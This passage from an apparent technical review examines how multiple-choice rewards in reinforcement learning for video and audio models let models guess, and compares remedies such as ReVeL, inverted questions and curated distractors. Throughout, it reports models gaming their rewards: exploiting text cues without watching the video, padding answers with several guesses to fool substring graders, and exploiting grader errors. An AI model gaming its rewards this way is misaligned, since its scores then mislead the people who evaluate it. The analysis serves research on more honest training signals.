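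Experiments on text show similar problems with rewards for accuracy alone. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for the share of true claims raised that share by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some facts were less relevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that another method rewarded true but off-topic claims. Models in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoided errors by giving very short answers.

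Maaz and colleagues tested a remedy that also rewards covering the reference events, using the harmonic mean of the two fractions. In the missile example, the trace with three statements would then earn more than a trace with one matching statement (0.80 versus 0.67) instead of less. TAC and VAS rose, but accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Maaz and colleagues suspect that the model wrote too many timestamps, because the reference traces don't list every relevant event. Counting the timestamps in its traces before and after training would help to test this.

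A correct timestamp doesn't show that the event determined the answer. Models can also answer correctly while pointing to the wrong moment, as they did on NExT-GQA, a benchmark cited by Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy. *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) proposes a reward that depends more directly on the frames. The method shuffles the frames around an event's start and end and rewards a trace if the shuffling makes it less probable.

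The reference traces also have a weakness, because Gemini was given the answer before it wrote them. It was told to write a natural train of thought leading to that answer, so it could start from the answer and look for supporting details. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on traces written this way lowered scores on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark by 16.2 points, compared with training on traces written without the answer. Telling the model that wrote the traces to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss.

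The problem is probably more serious for supervised fine-tuning, where Video-R2 imitates the whole trace, than for the timestamp reward, which needs only a correct description and time. Having the answer may even help Gemini find the right moment. Maaz and colleagues discarded traces that didn't match the answer, and people who checked 500 of the rest found no factual errors, so the true error rate is unlikely to exceed about 0.6%, or about 90 traces in the full set. But training on factually correct traces can still teach the model to justify an answer it has already chosen.

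*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a test that would help here. The model that writes the traces is given a wrong answer in place of the right one, and the test measures how often its traces support that answer. If Gemini, given the video and a wrong option, produced a trace that supported the option with a timestamped event that isn't in the video, its reference traces would be poor evidence of what careful viewing looks like.

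## ReVeL and other attempts to train without options

GRPO-CARE, ACRE and Video-R2 all leave the options in the prompt, so a model can still find the right letter by elimination and then write a trace that agrees with it. Open-ended questions remove the options. A model that missed the pop-up in the missile clip would have to come up with "a YouTube notification", which is much harder than ruling out a weather update. Open-ended answers are also harder to grade.

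### How much the options add

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, a commercial Google model, on six video benchmarks. They gave it the options without the video, then both, then the video without the options. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each open-ended answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option, and a rating of 80 or more counted as right. All figures are percentages:

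| Benchmark | Random choice | Options, no video | Options and video | No options, Anthropic judge | No options, OpenAI judge | Open answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
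| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 49.3 |

Without the video, Gemini kept 51% of its multiple-choice accuracy on average, partly because random guesses are sometimes right. Counting only accuracy above chance, it kept 29%, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. One EgoSchema question asks for two materials that someone used to stir paint, and only one of the five options names two. Taking away the options removes this cue.

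Accuracy fell by 10 to 58 points without the options, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the grading. The two judges sometimes differed by more than 10 points on the same answers. Across all the systems Piercy and colleagues tested, the average gap between the formats was 13 points when the cutoff for a correct answer was a rating of 50, 29 when it was 80, and 42 when it was 90.

For the last column, another model read each open-ended answer and picked the closest option, without seeing the video. On EgoSchema it picked the correct option 73.9% of the time, although the judges accepted fewer than a third of the same answers. EgoSchema often asks for a summary of a whole video, and two correct summaries can use quite different words. Most of the 58-point fall there probably comes from comparing summaries too strictly, so it is weak evidence of guessing.

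In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) found a gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores that strict grading explains less easily. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL 16 frames from an episode of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and asked in what order a named character changes outfits. With five options, it answered 37.2% of 129 questions correctly. When asked to describe the outfits in order, it scored 19.2% on 52 questions. None of those 52 answers was fully right, and the score comes from 20 answers that earned half credit.

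Guessing from the text can't explain the 37.2%, because Qwen scored only 25.6% when the frames were black. One of the five options is always "I don't know", so a model that ignores it would score about 25% by chance. The video clearly helped, but Qwen mostly wasn't following the character. When Al-Ratrout and colleagues changed only which character the question named, Qwen gave the same letter 69% of the time. It may have been picking the list of outfits that looked most familiar from the frames. This shortcut needs both the video and the options, so VidGround's filter would miss it.

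### Recognising an answer and guessing one

Options also help a model that attends closely to the video. For example, it might detect the pop-up in the missile clip but be unable to read the Russian. Without options, it might answer "an advertisement". With the four options, it could identify the YouTube notification from its layout and colours. This answer relies on the video, unlike one reached by ruling out a weather update, but both receive a correctness reward of 1.

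Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, estimate how much random guessing could add. If a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly without options and guesses among $K$ options on the rest, it would score

$$a + \frac{1-a}{K}$$

They added five distractors to each question in two open-ended tests of factual knowledge, one of them about images, and the models scored well above this figure. The same is true of Gemini on LVBench. It scored 63.8% without options under the more generous judge. Random guessing on the questions it missed would raise that to 72.9%, and guessing as well as it did without the video would raise it to 78.4%. With options, it scored 84.1%. The remaining 5.7 points most likely come from recognizing the right answer among the options and from overly strict judging, provided that the questions it missed are about as easy to guess as the others.

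Piercy and colleagues also tested video agents, which search a video in several steps before answering. They withheld the options until each agent had finished its search. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy was either higher than with ordinary multiple choice or at most 3.4 points lower. The options therefore help mainly with choosing an answer and do little to improve the search. But an agent can still eliminate options when it makes its final choice, so the test doesn't separate recognizing the right answer from guessing it.

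Options can change what a model reports seeing. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had to name the medium of a painting. When the options included egg tempera, it described a matte, chalky surface and correctly chose egg tempera. When "None of the above" replaced that option, it described the same surface as rich and layered and chose oil paint.

### How ReVeL rewrites a question

Some developers of text models had already moved away from multiple choice by early 2025. The team behind Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 dropped such questions from its reinforcement learning data, and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 team converted them to other formats. Liu and colleagues' method, ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), converts each question according to the type of answer it needs:

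| Type of answer | What changes | Example of a new reference answer | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | The question specifies the unit and layout | 4.87, 30.8 | Rule |
| Keyword | The options go, and the key lists accepted variants | BMW, BMW AG | Rule |
| Short description | The question asks for a fact in a few words | Working as the court painter to the king of Spain | Model |
| Judgment of each option | Each option becomes a statement to mark true or false | True, False, False, False, False | Rule |

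One question about a photograph asks for the manufacturer of a vehicle. The options are Mercedes-Benz, Ford, BMW, Hyundai and a statement that the image doesn't show this. ReVeL handles it as follows:

1. A rule looks for numerical answers. It finds none, so the question goes to a language model.
2. The language model reads the question, options and key, and decides whether the question would still have a single short answer without the options. It would, so the model labels it a keyword question.
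3. The model removes the options and rewrites the wording where necessary. "What is the manufacturer of the vehicle in the picture?" already makes sense alone, so it stays the same.
4. The model lists the accepted answers: "BMW", "Bayerische Motoren Werke" and "BMW AG". A further prompt adds missing variants, or rejects the question if the answer is too broad for keywords.
5. During training, a program compares each response with the list.

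A model that can't make out the badge can still guess BMW, but it now has to choose among all the carmakers it knows.

True-or-false lists give much less protection. If a model guesses each of five statements independently, it gets the whole list right 3% of the time. Once it learns that exactly one statement is true, its chance rises to 20%, the same as for the original question, and it can eliminate implausible statements as it could eliminate options. Liu and colleagues report in the supplement to the conference version, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026), that Qwen2.5-VL-7B marked more than one statement true in 63% of its wrong answers. Models don't seem to use the fact that only one statement is true before training, but GRPO could teach them to.

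### Training on the rewritten questions

Liu and colleagues converted 20,000 questions, about 5,000 from the ViRL collection and 15,000 from another. They compared the two formats on the ViRL questions by training the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question. All the training and test questions are about still images or text, not video.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four benchmarks in their original form and after rewriting by ReVeL:

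| Training | 3B, with options | 3B, rewritten | 7B, with options | 7B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Multiple choice | 40.5 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| Multiple choice and other open-ended questions | 41.8 | 21.8 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| ReVeL's rewritten questions | 40.7 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise a gain of about six points over the untrained models. Compared with multiple-choice training, ReVeL scored 8.3 points higher at 3B and 9.3 points higher at 7B on the rewritten tests, and at most one point lower on the original ones. A model can therefore get better at multiple-choice questions without training on them.

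Some of the advantage comes from practice with other answer formats. When the multiple-choice training also included ViRL's ordinary open-ended questions, the 7B model made up about half of the difference and the 3B model a quarter. (EVA, a system for video, also trains on a mixture of formats.) ReVeL's models had practised the exact layouts used in the rewritten tests, such as numbers separated by commas. On EMMA, a benchmark of physics and chemistry, half of the rewritten questions are true-or-false lists. The 3B model's score there rose from 5.7% to 18.6%, which accounts for nearly half of its total gain. Much of that rise could come from learning that exactly one statement is true. The 7B model's gain on MME-RealWorld, from 32.8% to 38.8%, is better evidence of improvement, because only about one in eight of those questions has such a list.

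Liu and colleagues also argue that multiple-choice training damages a model's ability to answer open-ended questions. In another test, they simply removed the options from questions that still made sense without them. After multiple-choice training, the 7B model's accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, fell from 21.4% to 17.1%. The 3B model's accuracy hardly changed, and neither model lost more than a point on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark. But the 7B model lost 6.6 points on ReVeL's version of MMLU-Pro, which suggests the unfamiliar answer formats caused some of the damage.

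### What replaces exact matching

Requiring a free answer to match the reference word for word is too strict. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its training data for audio models. When the question is what kind of environment a child is in and the reference answer is "Quiet indoor room", the response "The child is in a quiet indoor room" would score zero.

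In GRPO, this can erase the training signal. If a model is right half the time, but only a tenth of its right answers use the exact words of the reference, each rollout has a 5% chance of earning a reward. In 66% of groups of eight, every rollout scores zero. The model learns nothing from these groups, even though about half of their answers are right.

An all-zero group does no harm if the model doesn't know the answer. Without options, most groups of pure guesses would leave the model unchanged, whereas with four options GRPO updates the model on most such groups.

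Chen and colleagues therefore accept any response that contains the reference answer. Their program matches whole words, because a plain search for "male" would also match "female". But it doesn't check the meaning of the sentence, so if the reference is "quiet indoor room", it accepts "This is not a quiet indoor room". It also accepts "a park, a busy street or a quiet indoor room", so a model could earn the reward by listing several guesses. The program also rejects "horse and buggy" when the reference is "horse-drawn wagon".

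Video-R1 gives partial credit for shared words with ROUGE, and the practice continues. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VideoKR*, used ROUGE for open-ended video questions when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO. Suppose the reference is "The plate falls before the mug". ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order:

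| Response | Right? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug falls before the plate | No | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The mug falls last | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The wrong answer scores higher on both because it reverses the order of events but keeps all the words. Partial credit also prevents groups in which every answer scores zero, but GRPO then updates the model even when every answer in a group is wrong. If six wrong answers score 0.2 and two score 0.4, dividing by the standard deviation gives those two an advantage of +1.73, the same as two right answers would get in a group with six wrong ones. Fu and colleagues compared training datasets and used the same reward throughout, so their results don't show how much these errors matter.

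A model judge can recognise a paraphrase and detect that the plate and the mug have changed places, but it usually receives only the question, the reference and the response. Chen and colleagues used such a judge for testing and instructed it to accept answers more specific than the reference, so that "vacuum cleaner" counts as right when the reference is "mechanisms". Because the judge has no access to the clip's audio, it would also accept "vacuum cleaner" when the sound was a drill, and using it to supply the training reward would reinforce invented detail.

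Liu and colleagues tested ReVeL's grading, which combines rules with a judge, on 600 responses. It was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a judge alone, a difference of about seven responses. It accepted 0.3% of wrong answers, compared with 2.0% for the judge. The rules can still reject correct answers, such as a range written with "to" or a dash when the reference uses a tilde. The responses came from models that hadn't been trained against these graders, and a rare grading error can become common during training if the model finds a way to trigger it. This happened with the faulty graders in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

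### What open-ended training changed in audio models

Chen and colleagues compared the two formats for sound. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Audio with GRPO on questions about sound effects, music and speech. They then tested the models on 1,000 questions from MMAU, an audio benchmark, with the real clips and with silence of the same length. The table gives the gains over the untrained models in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

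| Training | Test | 3B, real audio | 3B, silence | 7B, real audio | 7B, silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With options | With options | +8.0 | +6.7 | +14.8 | +11.2 |
| With options | Open-ended | +1.2 | +0.5 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| Open-ended | Open-ended | +1.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 | +0.6 |

With options, most of the gain remained when the models were given no audio. Chen and colleagues conclude that training taught the models to exploit the text. Some of the gain had a simpler source. Before training, 17.2% of the 7B model's multiple-choice answers were not among the listed options, compared with 7.6% afterward. Learning to pick a listed option could therefore account for up to two thirds of the model's 14.8-point gain in accuracy.

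Open-ended training produced almost no gain under silence, which is the desired result, but it didn't make the models much better at using the audio either. The small gains may be partly due to how little training there was. At four questions per step, 200 steps cover only 800 questions, whereas Liu and colleagues trained for up to ten passes over their data. The reward also required the words of the reference, while the test accepted paraphrases.

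Many of the questions are also ambiguous without options. "At home" could be a correct answer to the question about the child, but the judge would probably reject it because the reference is "quiet indoor room". The untrained 3B model's score on MMAU fell from 63.1% to 27.1% when the options were removed. If much of that fall comes from correct answers that don't match the reference, better audio understanding would not recover those points.

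Removing the options also doesn't stop a model from guessing. In one MMAU clip, someone whistles "Mary Had a Little Lamb". Given four nursery rhymes as options, the trained 7B model chose the right one even when the clip was silent. Without the options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" to every version of the question that mentioned a nursery rhyme or children's song, with or without sound. Open-ended training would reward that guess on any clip where the tune was "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". A model asked where someone is pouring cooking oil can likewise answer "into a pan" without watching the video.

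### Questions that need their options

Liu and colleagues estimate that only 48.9% of MMLU-Pro questions and 44.1% of MMMU questions remain usable without their options. Some of the others refer to the list, such as those asking which of the following statements is true. Some have several right answers once the list is gone. "Ammonia is" has one right answer when the options are "an elementary substance" and "a compound", but without them "a gas" is also correct. Chen and colleagues rewrote hundreds of audio questions by rule, and six of them still presupposed a list, including one asking which genre is *not* part of a clip's style.

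Many of the video questions in earlier experiments also have more than one good answer. In SEED-Bench-R1, the correct answer is what a person did next, but a cook might reasonably have done several things. CLEVRER asks which event will happen if an object is missing, and there may be more than one. An open-ended version would mark good answers wrong unless its answer key listed all of them. ReVeL's true-or-false lists keep such questions usable, but they also show the model the options again.

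A judge also requires a lot of computation. With eight rollouts for each of 100,000 questions, it would have to read 800,000 responses per pass over the data. ReVeL reduces this work because rules can check the answers to between 72% and 96% of the rewritten questions in Liu and colleagues' four benchmarks.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. They turned text tasks that have no answer key, such as creative writing, into multiple-choice questions. They took about 20,000 prompts from datasets that pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, put the two responses in random order, and asked the model which was better. A program could then give a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

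When the model trained only on these choices, its own responses became very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary training, in which the model wrote responses and a reward model scored them. On seven benchmarks of conversation, writing and following instructions, the combined method beat training with the reward model alone by an average of 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 2.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one.

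Practice at recognising a better response seems to have helped these models write better ones, which is an argument for keeping some multiple-choice training. But with only two options, a random guess earns the reward half the time. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, a model can beat chance without judging what either response says.

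## Changing the options: several right answers and harder distractors

Developers can also keep the multiple-choice format but make the answer harder to guess. They can allow several options to be right, so the model has to evaluate each one, and make every distractor plausible, so it can't find the answer by eliminating absurd options.

### Turning "did" into "didn't"

In *Reinforcing Video Reasoning with Focused Thinking* (May 2025), Dang, Wu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to name every right option, with partial credit for an incomplete answer. Their method, TW-GRPO, is named after token weighting, a separate change they made to GRPO.

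Few video datasets have questions with several right answers, so Dang and colleagues devised a way to make them. One question in NExT-GQA asks why a boy picked up a present and moved to the sofa, with one right option out of five. A program changes "did" to "didn't" and reverses the key. With invented options, it works like this:

| Option | "Why did the boy...?" | "Why didn't the boy...?" | After random removal |
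|---|---|---|---|
| To open it | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| To throw it away | Wrong | Right | Right |
| To hide it | Wrong | Right | Removed |
| To give it to the dog | Wrong | Right | Right |
| To weigh it | Wrong | Right | Removed |

The last step removes some of the right options at random, which is meant to keep a model from learning that "didn't" means many right answers. But a model can still learn the simpler pattern that exactly one option is always wrong, and then it only has to guess which one to leave out. That guess is right one time in five with all five options, and one time in three after the removal shown here.

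Inverted questions can also be ambiguous. "Why didn't the boy pick up a present?" normally implies that he didn't pick one up, but the clip shows that he did, so the model has to read it as "Which of these was not his reason?" Inverting a question also works only if every original distractor is false. If the boy also wanted to hide the present, the new answer key is wrong. Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that their program is limited to exact string matches and questions in a fixed format.

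### What partial credit pays for a guess

When one of five options is correct, a random guess is right 20% of the time. When several can be correct, there are 31 possible non-empty sets of options, so a random set matches the correct one only 3.2% of the time. If the reward requires an exact match, all eight rollouts fail in 77% of groups of such guesses, and GRPO leaves the model unchanged. With a single correct option, all eight fail in only 17% of groups.

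Partial credit weakens this protection. With $P$ as the set of options the model names and $C$ as the correct set, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} |P|/|C| & \text{if } P \subseteq C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If B and D are right, naming B alone earns 0.5, and naming A and B earns nothing. With five options, of which $c$ are right, a random set earns $2^{c-1}/31$ on average:

| Right options | Random set | One random option | All five options |
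|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1 |

A model that selects one of the five options at random averages 0.20 however many are right. Selecting all five scores 0 on an inverted question, because one option is always wrong. But selecting two or three at random averages 0.30 on an inverted question, more than the 0.20 from guessing on an ordinary one.

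If no rollout in the group does better, a half-right answer can get as large an advantage as a fully right one would, as with ROUGE's partial credit.

The formula also favours short answers. Suppose the model is sure that B is right and unsure only about D. Naming both earns a higher expected reward than naming B alone only if D has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Under exact matching, the threshold is only one half. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses this kind of risk. If a model is much more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones, rewarding the partly correct ones can stall its progress towards fully correct ones. However, partial credit can help when one part of a task is much easier than another.

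### Separating the format from the token weighting

Dang and colleagues trained their main model without inverted questions. They used 1,000 counterfactual questions from CLEVRER, many of which already have several right options, and trained for 500 steps with at most 16 frames per video.

The token weighting compares the model's predictions at the same position across all eight rollouts. Positions where the predictions differ most get more weight in the update, and stock openings such as "The video shows" get almost none.

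The ablations cover the number of right answers in training, the reward and the weighting. The CLEVRER columns count only exact matches, and all figures are percentages:

| Training questions | Reward | Token weighting | CLEVRER, one right | CLEVRER, several right | CLEVRER, all | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Exact | No | 51.5 | 18.2 | 32.6 | 62.7 |
| Several | Exact | No | 50.4 | 32.3 | 41.1 | 65.1 |
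| Several | Partial | No | 58.3 | 28.1 | 41.2 | 64.6 |
| Several | Exact | Yes | 64.9 | 26.0 | 42.6 | 65.0 |
| Several | Partial | Yes | 60.9 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 65.8 |

The format alone raised the CLEVRER score by 8.5 points. Some of that gain comes from practice at naming several letters, which the test also requires. Partial credit alone added almost nothing overall and lowered accuracy on questions with several right answers, as one would expect if the model had started giving incomplete answers. Token weighting alone added 1.5 points, but the two together added 9.3.

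Much of that jump may not come from the token weights. Dang and colleagues also tested a version of TW-GRPO that they describe as having no token weights, and it scored 48.6% on CLEVRER, 7.4 points above plain GRPO with the same partial credit. TW-GRPO also drops the KL penalty and averages the update over all tokens in the group instead of within each response, so these changes are the most likely cause of the gain. Dropping the KL penalty also produced much of GRPO-CARE's improvement. The token weights would then add only 1.8 points on CLEVRER, though they add 3.7 on MMVU.

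The evidence for inversion is weaker. In separate runs with plain GRPO, Dang and colleagues trained on NExT-GQA and STAR questions, with and without inversion. Inversion lowered accuracy on questions with several right answers from 12.3% to 9.6% after training on NExT-GQA and from 2.6% to 1.5% after training on STAR. MMVU scores rose by 0.3 and 1.4 points, respectively. Learning to leave out one option after "didn't" would not help with questions without negation.

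TW-GRPO's headline result is that it beat Video-R1 by 18.8 points on CLEVRER. Plain GRPO trained on the same 1,000 questions achieved half of this lead. On the other five benchmarks, TW-GRPO scored between 1.4 points below and 0.8 points above the untrained Qwen2.5-VL answering directly.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Video-KTR*, later compared TW-GRPO with their own method, which uses ordinary questions from Video-R1's data and a different way of choosing tokens. It updates only the tokens that change most when the video is masked or shuffled, or about which the model is least certain. Both methods use the same 7-billion-parameter base model, but Video-KTR starts from Video-R1's fine-tuned version. With 16 frames, the scores in per cent were:

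| Model | Video-Holmes | VideoMMMU | MMVU | TempCompass | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1's fine-tuned model | 31.7 | 47.4 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| TW-GRPO | 32.9 | 51.3 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Video-KTR | 40.7 | 51.3 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 57.3 |

The two methods score about the same on three benchmarks, so a model doesn't need questions with several right answers to reach these scores. Much of Video-KTR's large lead on Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about suspense films, comes from its training data, which included 1,500 questions from the Video-Holmes training set. Plain GRPO trained on the same data scored 38.8% on Video-Holmes, apparently with 32 frames. When Wang and colleagues trained both methods with identical data and recipes, Video-KTR still scored higher.

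### The number of options

Adding distractors is a simpler way to make guessing less profitable. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, tested this in March 2026 with text questions and language models that can't take video. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.) They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and removed distractors at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. After GRPO training, accuracy in per cent was:

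| Model | Options in training | Tested with 2 options | Tested with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Untrained | 81.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.8 | 67.9 |

Each model did better when the test questions had as many options as the training questions. This is partly due to a preference for certain letters. After training on two-option questions, where only A or B could be correct, the two smaller models chose those letters too often on ten-option questions, although Guo and colleagues had spread the right answers evenly.

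Training on an equal mixture of all five option counts worked almost as well as the best single count. Averaged over the five tests, Llama scored 66.0% with the mixture and 66.1% with six options, its best single count. A mismatch between the option counts in training and testing could also affect video results. A model trained on four-option questions may look worse than it is on VideoMMMU, where random choice scores only 9.8%.

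### Two options and a strong distractor

Guo and colleagues then kept only one distractor per question and varied how tempting it was. They sampled eight answers to the full question and defined a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. If a model is wrong five times and picks one distractor in four of them, that distractor's strength is 0.8. Accuracy on the ten-option test, in per cent, was:

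| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| Random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Strongest for the model in training | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

Weak distractors clearly did harm. Choosing the strongest distractor instead of a random one helped by less than a point, which could be chance. Guo and colleagues don't report these two models' scores on this test before training, so the table doesn't show how much two-option training improved them.

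In the missile question, the strength of the distractors can matter more than their number. If the only distractor is a weather update, nearly every rollout is right without the video, so GRPO has almost no reward differences to learn from. Suppose the distractor is instead "a YouTube copyright notice", and a model that reasons from the text alone chooses it 70% of the time. If rollouts that use the video are right 90% of the time and make up half the total, their expected advantage is 1.22 higher than that of the text-only rollouts. This gap is nearly as large as the 1.31 between using the video and guessing blindly among four options. In Guo and colleagues' runs with the weakest distractors, the share of questions on which every rollout was right rose quickly, and the responses became shorter.

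### How the new distractors are built

Guo and colleagues' method, Iterative Distractor Curation, keeps the question and right answer and rewrites the distractors:

1. The model in training answers the question several times, giving only a letter. A program discards any distractor it never picks.
2. A language model, by default the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, writes replacements. A separate check rejects any that mean the same as the right answer.
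3. The model answers again, and the program keeps each replacement that it picks at least once.
4. When every place is full, the generator writes a rival to the weakest distractor. The rival takes its place only if the model picks it more often.
5. After seven rounds, the program chooses the version with the most working distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one the model gets right least often.

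In one worked example, a man becomes dizzy five days after treatment for a heart attack. The right answer is a harsh murmur at the lower left of the breastbone, and the generator writes other murmurs as distractors, such as a soft one at the apex of the heart. However, the options printed as the original set are identical to the final ones, so the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't show an improvement.

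Guo and colleagues trained on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and tested on five medical benchmarks. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original options | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Best of three conversions to open-ended questions | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| New distractors | 42.6 | 51.9 |

Guo and colleagues list gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points among their contributions, measured against the untrained models. The gains over training on the original options are 1.7 and 2.5 points. Three repeated runs with the new distractors had a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The baseline scores listed beside them match the untrained models, so the variation in training on the original options is unknown. Models trained on distractors they wrote themselves averaged 42.4% and 52.5%, about the same as with distractors from larger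 models.

Guo and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3.1 and then human reviewers to check how often a right answer followed flawed reasoning. The new distractors reduced the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%. Going from two options to ten reduced it from 24.1% to 9.5%. If every flawed response had ended in a random guess, five times as many options should have cut the rate to about 5%, so some flawed reasoning probably still favoured the right option.

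### What would have to change for video

Developers can match the number of options without looking at the clips. To measure a distractor's strength, they need to test the question both with the video, to see which options a viewer confuses, and without it, to see which options a model can eliminate from the text. In the cooking-oil question, a model that sees the wok may never choose "into a saucepan", so Guo and colleagues' procedure would discard that option, even though it stops a model without the video from finding the wok by elimination.

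The generator also needs information about what the clip contains. The prompts in *OmniReasoner* require distractors to refer to things that appear in the video. *CaST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions about video, uses one distractor based on the question's text and another based on an object in the video that played no causal role. It then adds a slightly altered version of each distractor and of the right answer, for six options in all. Because all three have a near copy, a model can't find the right answer by looking for the option that has one.

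Generated distractors can still carry cues. If people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote all the distractors, a model could learn to tell the two styles apart. *SUREON* (2026), a benchmark of surgical videos, tests for this by fine-tuning a model on the questions and options alone, then measuring its blind accuracy, which should stay near chance (25% with three distractors and 14.3% with six). This can reveal cues that a model misses without fine-tuning, like those Shin and colleagues' models learned from filtered questions. Guo and colleagues' procedure has no such test, but their MedQA gains can't come from a difference in style, because the test questions kept their original options.

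A generated distractor can also be accidentally correct. Guo and colleagues checked candidate distractors for 5,000 MedQA questions and found that 222 questions had candidates equivalent to the right answer, such as "Thiamine" where the answer was "Vitamin B1". Their check compares meanings, so on video questions it would miss an option that differs from the right answer but is also true of the clip. Selecting the strongest distractors makes this problem worse, because a model that interprets the clip accurately will often choose such an option.

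Piercy and colleagues found a question about on-screen text in LVBench, a published benchmark, in which options A and D are both "RACE TO RESCUE" but only D counts as right. If a training question had the same fault and eight rollouts all read the words correctly, with four choosing A and four choosing D, GRPO would give those that chose A an advantage of −1 and those that chose D an advantage of +1.

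## EVA and ReWatch-R1: checking whether the evidence supports the answer

Better distractors make guessing harder, but checking only the chosen letter still doesn't show whether the model found the right part of the video. EVA and ReWatch-R1 add a second model that tries to answer the same question from the evidence the first model collected. The evidence is a set of frames in EVA and a list of written observations in ReWatch-R1.

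### How EVA chooses its frames

Video-R1 and most of its successors receive a fixed set of frames, but *EVA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) trains the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to choose its own. The model starts with only the question and the video's length. It then calls a tool with a start time, an end time, a number of frames and a resolution. After looking at the frames, it either calls the tool again or answers.

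In one example, EVA must identify what triggers a "GOAAAAAL!!" animation in a 397-second recording of a game. It requests ten small frames from the whole video, then 100 larger ones from a 50-second stretch, and answers that the animation starts when the ball enters the goal. The search looks sensible, but anyone could guess that answer from the question alone.

Training had three stages. The model first imitated about 10,000 example searches produced by a larger model. It then learned from 11,000 searches labelled good or bad. The bad ones also came from the larger model, including some where a judge model found that the larger model had answered without enough frames. The last stage was GRPO on 9,600 open-ended questions, scored with ROUGE, and 1,100 multiple-choice questions.

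### The reward rule

For multiple-choice questions, a copy of the base model acts as a judge. It receives the question and the frames from EVA's last tool call, but not EVA's trace. The accuracy reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if EVA and the judge both answer correctly} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

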